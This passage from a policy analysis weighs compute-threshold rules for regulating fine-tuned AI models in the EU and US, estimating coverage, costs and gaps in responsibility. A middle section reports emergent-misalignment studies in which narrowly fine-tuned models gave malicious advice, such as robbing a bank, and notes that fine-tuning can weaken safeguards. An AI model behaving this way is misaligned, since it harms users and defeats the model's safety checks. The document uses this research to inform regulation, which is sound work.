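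Reinforcement learning, which can use much more compute, also depends heavily on its starting point. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved at 8 to 11 stages of pretraining. When the total compute budget was small, the extra reinforcement learning made possible by stopping pretraining early did not make up for the weaker start. As budgets grew, the best split gave a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact split may not carry over to large ones.

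That shift matters for derivatives such as Composer 2, for which Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model had taken. It would be wrong to say that such a model gets most of its capability from its base. Cumulative counting still works for it because the total includes the large amount of compute used in the modification. The premise that a derivative inherits most of its capability is needed only for small modifications, and the evidence for it is good in those cases.

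Cumulative counting misses large capability gains from small fine-tuning runs when the base model is well below the threshold. Suppose a fine-tuner achieved Toolformer's gain on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. On the tests where it improved, the derivative would perform like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold for systemic risk, but its cumulative compute would be only 1.001 × 10^24 FLOP. If the base model was already near or above the threshold, cumulative counting would capture the derivative, but it would have done so even without the capability gain.

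Critics can reply that most fine-tunes make no such gains. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks but usually only adjusts a model's general capabilities. They mention exceptions, including a method that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. This objection to the inheritance premise fails because a derivative whose general ability is unchanged is as capable as its base. It is a better objection to making every fine-tuner repeat the base model's tests.

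The cumulative total is misleading when fine-tuning makes a model less capable. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. Training a model to forget hazardous biology, for example, raises the total even though it makes the model less dangerous. The total also rises when a company narrows a model until it can do little except process insurance claims. Inherited compute is a reasonable basis for presuming that a model is capable, but a fine-tuner should be able to rebut that presumption with tests.

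### Treating equally capable models alike

Suppose one company trains a model from scratch with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and another gets an equally capable model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B for $700. Under incremental counting, only the first company's model passes the European threshold, even though customers and criminals can use both models for the same things. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that the law should treat models with the same capabilities equally, whatever technique produced them.

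They would count only fine-tuning that is large relative to the base model's training. They thought counting all fine-tuning would be undesirable, because it would include routine work such as aligning a model with human preferences, and impractical, because so many people fine-tune models.

A more basic objection is that equally capable models can add different amounts of risk. The company that trained from scratch created a new capable model, while the company that fine-tuned Llama started from a model anyone could already download. If the fine-tuned version is no more dangerous than Llama, releasing it changes little. Casper and colleagues use similar reasoning when they propose excluding the compute behind free, open resources. Strictly equal treatment would also impose full duties on someone who uploads an unmodified copy, which would achieve nothing.

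The objection holds for the insurance model but not for the one that plans work with pathogens, which may be much more dangerous than the base model it was built from. But the reason to examine that model is what the fine-tuner changed, which a count of Llama's compute doesn't measure. Equal capability is therefore a good reason to put a derivative in the same legal class as its base, but a weaker reason to give the fine-tuner all the duties of a company that trained a model from scratch.

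Cumulative counting alone also doesn't ensure equal treatment. European guidance leaves out an older model's training compute when a developer trains a new model on its outputs (distillation), yet the new model can benefit greatly from that compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models in one comparison matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and that MiniMA took 50 times less compute than the Llama model it was distilled from. They propose allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold from such reuse. Without a correction of this kind, cumulative counting treats fine-tuners more strictly than distillers whose models may be just as capable.

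### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

The second argument concerns a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that these can change and alter the risk even when the model's capabilities stay the same. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the experiment.

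Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found it in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones.

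Models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not become misaligned. This comparison is close to a laboratory version of the insurance and pathogen cases. The base model was the same and the runs were about the same size, so a rule based only on compute could not have distinguished the misaligned models from the others.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but token counts give a rough estimate of how much the fine-tune added. If the 6,000 examples averaged 1,000 tokens, each was used once, and OpenAI pretrained the model on ten trillion tokens, the fine-tune added 0.00006% to the original compute. All three inputs are assumptions, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the true figure is below 0.1%.

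An experiment on an open-weight model allows a firmer estimate. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained separate low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Each resulting model answered 168 prompts outside its training subject, eight times each. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers counted coherent answers with very low alignment scores as misaligned. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

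The medical run had 397 updates of 16 examples, each at most 2,048 tokens long, so it processed at most 13 million tokens. Adapters need four operations per parameter per token:

4 × (3 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's prices, that costs about 11 cents. If Alibaba pretrained the base model on at least a trillion tokens, the modification added less than 0.001% to its compute. To meet Europe's one-third test, the run would have had to be tens of thousands of times larger.

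In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the effect on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with financial advice, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and to resist becoming misaligned again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This is also a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the damage from insecure code.

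Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary human writing can cause broad misalignment, which matters because most fine-tuners do not train on deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues saw it from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got broad misalignment from human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones, but both had some. The question-and-answer format may explain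 part of the conflict, since the forum data had it too.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, a model fine-tuned on a harmless subject can still be harmful, so even the insurance company would have a reason to test its model. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

None of this shows that small fine-tunes are causing serious harm outside laboratories. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples surprisingly scarce, perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. The open models in these experiments had 3 to 32 billion parameters, well below the size at which cumulative counting would usually put them over 10^25 FLOP. The GPT-4o results are the main evidence that the effect also occurs in much larger models, and they are enough to refute the assumption that a small modification must have only minor effects.

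### When the base model has already been assessed

The provider of a large base model may already have tested it for dangerous capabilities. If thousands of fine-tuners repeat those tests, nearly all will get the same results, at a cost many can't afford. This objection is largely right for fine-tunes like the insurance model. The evidence for inheritance strengthens it, because tests that draw out a base model's latent abilities should also reveal most of what a small fine-tune could unlock.

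It assumes that an assessment exists, which is not certain for a base model below the threshold or, in Europe, one released before August 2025. An assessment of the original weights may also be a poor guide to how a modified version behaves. A provider could in principle predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model and leave a safety margin, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will arrive soon.

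Some effects of fine-tuning may be predictable. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how safely it would answer individual questions afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. That could help a provider find the subjects on which its model is most easily corrupted, but the provider still would not know which of its unknown downstream users will train on bad data.

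The better reply is to make the second assessment smaller, since a regulator can count the base model's compute without requiring every test to be repeated. The European Commission already limits the ordinary duties of fine-tuners above one third to documenting the modification, and a law could let a fine-tuner rely on the base model's assessment and test only what its own training might have changed. The objection is then to the amount of work a duty involves, not to the counting rule.

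A smaller assessment still has to include the right tests. Rao and colleagues ran a standard benchmark of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal, because the models had mainly become worse at answering harmless questions. A fine-tuner who repeated only that benchmark could have reported no problems.

### Legal reach and identifying risk

Cumulative counting gives a regulator legal reach over derivatives of large models, meaning the authority to demand documents, tests or incident reports. Identifying risk means working out which of those derivatives are dangerous. Once the base model is above the threshold, every derivative is covered, so coverage carries no information about the modification:

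P(dangerous | covered) = P(dangerous)

If a base model above the threshold has 10,000 derivatives, ten of them dangerous, cumulative counting covers all 10,000. That list includes every dangerous model but is too long for a regulator to check. An inspector who picked from it at random would have a one in a thousand chance of finding a dangerous model, the same as without the rule. If the dangerous models were all made with small runs, an incremental rule such as the one-third test would give the regulator a short list, perhaps five derivatives, that included none of them.

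Covering more developers still has some value when the regulator can't inspect them all. If one of the ten models is involved in an attack, a regulator that already has authority over it can demand the training records and order the developer to act without first establishing that the law applies. Fine-tuners who know this may also be more careful. A duty to report incidents binds only the developers the law covers, but it requires very little inspection.

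But cumulative counting does not guarantee that a regulator can reach the person who made the modified model. Under the European rules, the pathogen model can be in the regulated class while its maker has no provider duties. A law could also provide reach without cumulative counting, by letting a regulator investigate any modified model, whatever its compute, when there is evidence of serious danger.

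A regulator needs evidence about what changed to find the dangerous ten, and some of the available tests would miss them. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two ways of measuring how much a modified model differs from the original. One profiles each model's abilities in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences. The other compares their answers to the same questions. They prefer the profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one, because profiles reflect broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions.

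For this purpose, comparing models' answers should be preferred to comparing profiles of their abilities. Proponents of profiles acknowledge that a profile would not register a model's improvement at only a few specific tasks, and planning work with pathogens could be one of them. A profile of abilities would also miss emergent misalignment, which is a change in propensities. Comparing answers would work better if the questions covered both hazardous biology and everyday requests for advice, although somebody would have to choose those questions and keep them up to date.

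Pacchiardi and colleagues also say that regulators should not assume that compute predicts changes in behaviour. They propose testing this by applying one type of fine-tuning to several models in varying amounts and measuring how much each model's abilities change. They propose setting a compute threshold only if the amount of fine-tuning predicts the change. The results from *s1* and from the matched sets of good and bad advice suggest that the prediction would be poor unless it also accounted for the training data.

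## How many fine-tuners cumulative counting would cover

According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, reported in August 2026 that 151,448 models had been built on Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Almost all of those come from base models below 10^25 FLOP, so their fine-tuners would stay below the threshold for systemic risk even under cumulative counting, unless they spent millions of dollars on computing. This counts against the common objection that cumulative counting would cover thousands of small developers.

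### What the derivative totals include

Published counts of derivatives differ by a factor of two or more. A count from late 2024 put Llama derivatives on Hugging Face above 80,000. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* put them at 27,000 in mid-2025, and the August 2026 report implies about 32,000, since Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama. The drop after 2024 probably reflects a change in definitions rather than fewer derivatives. Qwen's counts also depend on the definition. In mid-2025, 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. The lower figures are the better starting point, because a tag doesn't show that a model inherited any weights.

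Many derivatives involve no new training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example, an IBM Granite model, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Five of its 18 direct descendants were fine-tunes. The other 13 were quantised versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

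The quantised share seems to be lower for Qwen. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on personal computers. These conversions are 19% of Qwen's derivatives, but the quantised share is higher because other quantised formats exist.

The totals also miss some models. Laufer and colleagues could trace a relationship between models only if the uploader had recorded it, and a company that keeps its fine-tuned weights private, as Cursor does with Composer 2, doesn't upload them. For a law aimed at commercial products, these missing models may matter more than the thousands of public ones that nobody uses.

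### Which open base models exceed the thresholds

The table lists well-known open-weight models in order of training compute. Most estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The figure for Kimi K2 comes from the formula 6PD, using the 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens given in *Kimi K2* (2025), the developer's technical report. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same formula. The derivative counts are for whole model families, and a dash means no figure.

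| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | New compute needed to pass 10^25 | Recorded derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10^24 | About 7 × 10^24 | 6,000 (all DeepSeek, mid-2025) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Included above |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 151,448 (all Qwen, August 2026) |
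| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 32,000 (all Llama, August 2026) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | Included in Qwen |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | None | – |
| Kimi K3 | Probably about 1.9 × 10^25 | None | – |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None | – |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | None | – |
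| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | Included in Llama |

A company that fine-tunes Kimi K2 with 10^21 FLOP has a cumulative total of 3.0 × 10^24, well under the threshold. Cumulative counting would cover its model only if the company added another 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4.9 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If it used the same 10^21 FLOP, which costs $700, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, its model would be covered because the base model's training compute already exceeds the threshold.

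Google's 82,506 derivatives, the second-largest total in the August report, are probably all below the threshold too. A model with 31 billion parameters, the size of Google's open Gemma 4 31B, would need more than 54 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The models that small developers can afford to run are even further below the threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 208 trillion tokens, and a one-billion-parameter model about 1,700 trillion. According to The AI Wire, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all Hugging Face downloads.

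The newest large models are passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's public description of the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. At that size, K3 passes the threshold at 16 trillion training tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for K2. Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, and training K3 on the same amount would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's latest flagship is a closer case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters for the Pro version, which therefore passes the threshold only above 34 trillion tokens. The smaller Flash version, with 13 billion active parameters, would need 128 trillion.

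The estimates for older models are also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI based its figure for Mistral Large 2 partly on the model's test scores, and it found that estimates based on scores alone were off by an average factor of 2.2. If the figure is too high by that factor, the model falls just under 10^25, and cumulative counting would not cover those who fine-tuned it.

Exceeding the threshold is also a poor sign that a model is among the best open models. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while the original GPT-4 scores 126 despite using 3.6 times the training compute. A cumulative threshold of 10^25 FLOP can therefore cover a light derivative of a much weaker model from 2024 but not one of Kimi K2.5.

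None of the open models in the table comes near 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. Kimi K3 would have to be trained on 160 trillion tokens to reach it. The dispute over whether SB 53 counts another company's training run therefore doesn't affect people who fine-tune these models.

An open release of Grok 3 would change this. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained the model with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and TechBriefly (2026) reported in February that Elon Musk had confirmed plans to release it openly. Once the weights are public, the inherited-compute reading of SB 53 would apply to anyone who fine-tunes them. The number of fine-tuners covered might stay small if xAI reused the Grok 2 licence. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that this licence forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models and puts conditions on commercial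 use.

Merging could unexpectedly put a model over the European threshold, because European guidance adds up the compute behind each model in a merge. Suppose a hobbyist averages the weights of two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-72B. Both contain the same pretraining run, which a sensible rule would count once, for a total of about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, the guidance could count it twice and reach 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP, although the merge itself involved no training. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merges become more popular, they could eventually connect nearly every model family on Hugging Face. Any law that uses cumulative counting should say that shared ancestors count once, and the estimates below assume this rule.

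### From repositories to regulated developers

Hugging Face repositories are folders of model files, so counting them doesn't show how many people or companies a law would cover. Converting one count into the other takes several steps, and none has good data. The table lists each assumption so that readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded derivatives of open bases above 10^25 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
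| Share left without copies and quantised versions | 28% | 50% | 81% |
| Share that someone offers commercially | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Models per developer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Multiplier for unrecorded derivatives | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuners of bases above 10^25 | Under 1 | 17 | 608 |
| Developers who cross from a smaller base | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Total under cumulative counting | 1 | 20 | About 620 |

The middle column works like this:

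500 × 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 3 × 2 ≈ 17

The starting number is the weakest part of the estimate. Even the high figure, 2,000, equals only 6% of all Llama derivatives, and it must also cover derivatives of the other four large models. Hardware is the main reason to expect so few. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so a developer needs eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up only 16 gigabytes.

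The quantised share comes from the two families described earlier. If 5 of 18 derivatives are fine-tunes, as among Granite's direct descendants, 28% remain. Removing only Qwen's GGUF conversions leaves 81%.

The commercial share matters because European law applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even when they are free. Download figures are a rough guide to that share. Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The share of models with a real audience is therefore probably between 1.5% and 50%. But a popular model can still be a hobby project. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, attributes 38.7% of them to unaffiliated users in one of its breakdowns, more than to any country. Conversely, a commercial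 model with three corporate customers may have almost no downloads.

The last two adjustments, for developers with several models and for private derivatives, are guesses. Both could be wrong by more than the ranges allow, particularly if many companies have privately fine-tuned Kimi K3 for their own products. The estimate includes developers outside Europe, because anyone in Europe can download what they publish.

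Among developers who start from a base model below the systemic-risk threshold, Cursor is the only one cumulative counting would certainly cover. If Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right and the base supplied a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Cursor contributed 1.7 × 10^25 of that, which exceeds the threshold even without the base model's compute.

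"Thousands" becomes plausible if the same method starts from a lower threshold. The Qwen, Google and Meta families together have about 292,000 recorded derivatives. If between 30% and 90% of these come from bases above 10^23 FLOP, with 60% as the middle case, the other assumptions give roughly 300 developers at the low end, 6,000 in the middle and 80,000 at the high end. The threshold explains nearly all of the difference between 20 and 6,000, because only the first row of the middle column changes.

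### Coverage under each rule

The next table extends the estimate to the other counting rules. It gives the number of developers who would satisfy each formula today.

| Rule | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, 10^25 | 1 | 20 | 620 |
| Incremental, 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| One-third test, total above 10^25 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Two-tier, 10^25 and 3 × 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Cumulative, 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
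| Cumulative, 10^23 | 300 | 6,000 | 80,000 |
| One-third test, total above 10^23 | 1 | 6 | 800 |

Under incremental counting, a fine-tuner is covered only if it does about $7 million of computing itself, at Heim and Koessler's prices. Cursor has done that much, and the table assumes that zero to nine other fine-tuners have too.

The one-third row at 10^25 contains the developers who started from a base below the threshold and crossed it. It assumes that nobody has fine-tuned a base already above the threshold with more than a third of that base's compute, which would cost at least $4.2 million even with Nemotron-4 340B. At 10^23, the row assumes that 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of developers exceed a third of the base's compute, and it counts Cursor at the low end. Fine-tuning typically takes 1% of pretraining compute or less, so the lower shares are more believable. Small base models are the main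 uncertainty because exceeding a third of their compute costs little, about $30,000 for a base trained with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

For the two-tier test, the shares of fine-tuners who add at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model above the threshold are zero, 1% and 5%. Cursor isn't in that row because its base model was below 10^25 FLOP.

The gap in the European rules described earlier affects a real model, Qwen2.5-72B. Adding more than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would push a derivative past 10^25, but its developer would become a provider only above 2.6 × 10^24. A company that spent between $1.5 million and $1.8 million fine-tuning it would make a model in the systemic-risk class without owing a provider's duties.

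These numbers apply while few popular open models are above 10^25. If a single new base model above the threshold attracted 6,000 derivatives, as many as DeepSeek's whole family had in mid-2025, the count would rise by about 200 developers under the middle assumptions. Kimi K3 could plausibly be such a model, although its size will discourage most hobbyists.

Forecasts suggest that the number of large base models will keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI, divided it between training and other uses, and spread the training share across models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. Their results are cumulative counts of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

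| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because both used the same database.

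Neither forecast includes fine-tunes. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 started from V3's weights, and says the many variants are hard to track. Kumar and Manning warn that regulation could affect more models than they estimate because the law may also apply to companies that modify models.

At least four of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 now have downloadable weights. If the same proportion of 165 models were open in 2028, there would be about 20 open bases. The middle estimate is 17 fine-tuners for today's five large open bases, or 3.4 per base. At that rate, 20 bases would have about 70 fine-tuners. Cumulative counting would then cover about 235 models or developers, and less than a third of them would be fine-tuners. This rough estimate assumes developers keep fine-tuning old models as new ones appear, which they often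 don't.

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would avoid most of this growth. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26, which would put such a threshold at 5 × 10^25 or higher. No open model in the table above exceeds that, so the threshold would not cover light fine-tunes of any of them.

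### The cost of wide coverage

The number of developers is only half of the burden:

total burden = number covered × cost of the duty for each

A small duty on many developers can cost less in total than a large duty on a few. Suppose that a short registration, in which the developer names its base model, describes its training data and gives a contact, takes five hours. Suppose also that a full risk assessment takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and that an hour costs $100. These are round numbers for comparison. An assessment at a large laboratory could cost many times more, and one by a fine-tuner who could rely on the base-model provider's tests might cost far less.

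| Rule and duty | Developers, middle (high) | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative 10^25, registration | 20 (620) | 100 (3,100) | $10,000 ($310,000) |
| Cumulative 10^25, full assessment | 20 (620) | 40,000 (1.24 million) | $4 million ($124 million) |
| One-third test with total above 10^25, full assessment | 3 (10) | 6,000 (20,000) | $600,000 ($2 million) |
| Cumulative 10^23, registration | 6,000 (80,000) | 30,000 (400,000) | $3 million ($40 million) |
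| Cumulative 10^23, full assessment | 6,000 (80,000) | 12 million (160 million) | $1.2 billion ($16 billion) |

On these assumptions, registering 6,000 developers costs less than making 20 of them do a full assessment. Wide coverage can therefore be affordable if the duties are light. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest that governments can make the requirements more proportionate for less risky base models, or exclude some base models altogether.

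The totals do not show the cost to each developer. A full assessment would cost the company with the $700 fine-tune $200,000, nearly 300 times what it spent on computing. Many companies in that position would choose a smaller base model or drop the project. Registration would cost $500, which is tolerable for a business but a lot for a student. The limited duties in recital 109 and California's revenue threshold are existing ways to keep the cost per developer down.

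The regulator also learns less from a registration than from an assessment, because a developer can fill in a form without finding out whether its training made the model dangerous. Without an estimate of how much harm each would prevent, it isn't clear whether $10,000 of registrations or $4 million of assessments is better value.

### What regulators could review

Regulators' time sets another limit. Suppose an office has 30 model reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 48,000 hours in total. If following one model's full assessment takes 200 hours a year, the office can handle 240 models.

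The 20 developers in the middle estimate would need 4,000 hours, a twelfth of the office's capacity. The 620 in the high estimate would need 124,000 hours, more than two and a half times that capacity. By 2028, Kumar and Manning's 165 base models would take 33,000 hours and the projected 70 fine-tuners another 14,000, for a total of 47,000 hours, nearly all of the office's time. The real load should be lighter because some of those base models will be available only outside Europe or no longer on the market, but base models alone would still use most of the office's time. Fine-tuners would worsen an existing shortage but wouldn't be its main cause.

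Registrations are much easier to process. At 15 minutes each, 6,000 would take 1,500 hours. The flow of new models matters more than the initial stock, since Constellation Research reports that Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivative repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. If half are actual fine-tunes and a tenth of those are commercial, the office would receive about ten registrations a day from Qwen's family alone, or about 3,600 a year. It could file these in under 1,000 hours, but it couldn't read the training data for each model.

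### Finding out whether the law applies

Even if the duties are light, every commercial fine-tuner has to work out whether they apply, including the great majority whom the law doesn't cover. If 6,000 developers each spend three hours on this, they use 18,000 hours, worth $1.8 million. A cumulative threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 20 of them, and registering would cost those 20 only $10,000 in total, so the checking would cost 180 times as much as the registration.

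A public list of base models above the threshold would remove most of that cost. If looking up a base model took five minutes, the 6,000 developers would spend 500 hours in total, worth $50,000. The regulator would have to take responsibility for uncertain cases such as Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This makes sense because one office can estimate a model's compute once and spare hundreds of fine-tuners from doing it separately. Developers who add millions of dollars of training to a smaller base would still have to calculate the combined compute themselves, but they can afford the work.

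The list helps only if developers know which base model they started from. That is usually easy for someone who downloads Llama from Meta, but harder for someone who downloads the fourth version in a chain. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had descriptions with wording that suggests automatic generation. Hugging Face's tags can still record the parent, so software could trace most family trees automatically. Tracing fails when someone omits the tag, which a company might do to hide its model's origin.

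An exemption by size is even easier to check, because a company knows its own revenue. If the law exempted small developers from every duty, they would have almost nothing else to check. That would also exempt a small firm that spent $700 teaching Llama to plan work with pathogens. If the law exempted small developers only from the full assessment, that firm would stay on the register, but every small developer would still have to look up its base model.

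## Effects on base-model providers and open release

When a law exempts a small fine-tuner, responsibility for checking the fine-tuned model falls to the base-model provider or to nobody. Open-weight providers are poorly placed to do this because they cannot see most of what people do with a downloaded model, cannot recall it, and usually earn nothing from derivatives. Lenient rules for fine-tuners can therefore give providers a reason to release less.

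### How each rule divides the work

A law could use one formula both to decide which models it covers and to assign duties. The table applies such a law to the company that spent $700 fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B.

| Counting rule | The fine-tuner | Meta, the base-model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Assesses and documents its own version | Assesses the base model; fine-tuners ask it for test results |
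| Incremental | No duties | Assesses the base model; answers for the fine-tuned version only if the law says so |
| Relative test | No duties below the set fraction | As under incremental counting, but fine-tuners also need its compute figure |
| Two-tier test | No duties below the second threshold | As under incremental counting; SB 1047 did make providers consider derivatives |

Only cumulative counting makes this fine-tuner responsible for its own version. Meta's responsibility could then be mostly limited to its own release, but it might lose fine-tuners who choose a smaller base model to avoid the duties. Under the other three rules, Meta keeps those users but is the only party a regulator could hold responsible for what they make.

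Courts decide who pays for damage under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, not by these formulas, so a fine-tuner with no regulatory duties can still lose a lawsuit. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the revised Product Liability Directive, the EU law on compensation for defective products. They want the new provider under the AI Act and the new manufacturer under the Directive always to be the same party. If the one-third test alone decided both roles, people harmed by a $700 fine-tune would have no claim against the fine-tuner as manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg avoid this by adding a test of the modification's consequences.

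### Europe's responsibility gap

The law firm Orrick infers from the guidelines' silence about modifications below one third that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes it had no part in. Orrick allows an exception, based on the Blue Guide, for a company that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark.

The exception is too broad to be consistent with the rest of the guidance. Fine-tuners normally publish under a new name, so most of them would become providers, but the European Commission says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

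Orrick's main inference is also doubtful. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count only the provider's own later training as part of its model, so the provider's duty to keep documentation current doesn't clearly extend to versions modified by others. On this reading, which seems the better one, nobody has to document the $700 fine-tune or summarise its training data. Orrick warns that such a gap could undermine the Act's transparency aims, because new data can give a model different biases and risks.

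Providers would also struggle to comply if Orrick's reading were right, because the Act does not require fine-tuners to tell them anything. Orrick advises providers to obtain the information through contracts that include reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for any fines resulting from a fine-tuner's breach. A provider can negotiate such terms with a business customer, but it has no comparable relationship with thousands of anonymous downloaders.

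The Commission justified the one-third test partly on the ground that providers of systemic-risk models cannot foresee the effects of larger modifications. This doesn't imply that they can foresee the effects of every smaller one, and the guidelines don't claim that they can. Stripping out a model's safeguards takes very little compute and is predictable, because people routinely do it to popular open models, but training on an unusual private dataset may take just as little compute and be impossible to anticipate.

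The Act makes providers of systemic-risk models partly responsible for predictable changes to them. Its definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread along the value chain, so an adequate assessment of Llama 3.1 405B should consider the risk of someone fine-tuning it on pathogen data. If the same person starts from Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI puts below 10^25 FLOP, nobody has to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates either Kimi K2.5 or the fine-tuned version as a systemic-risk model. The gap in risk assessment is therefore widest for small modifications of strong models just outside the systemic-risk class.

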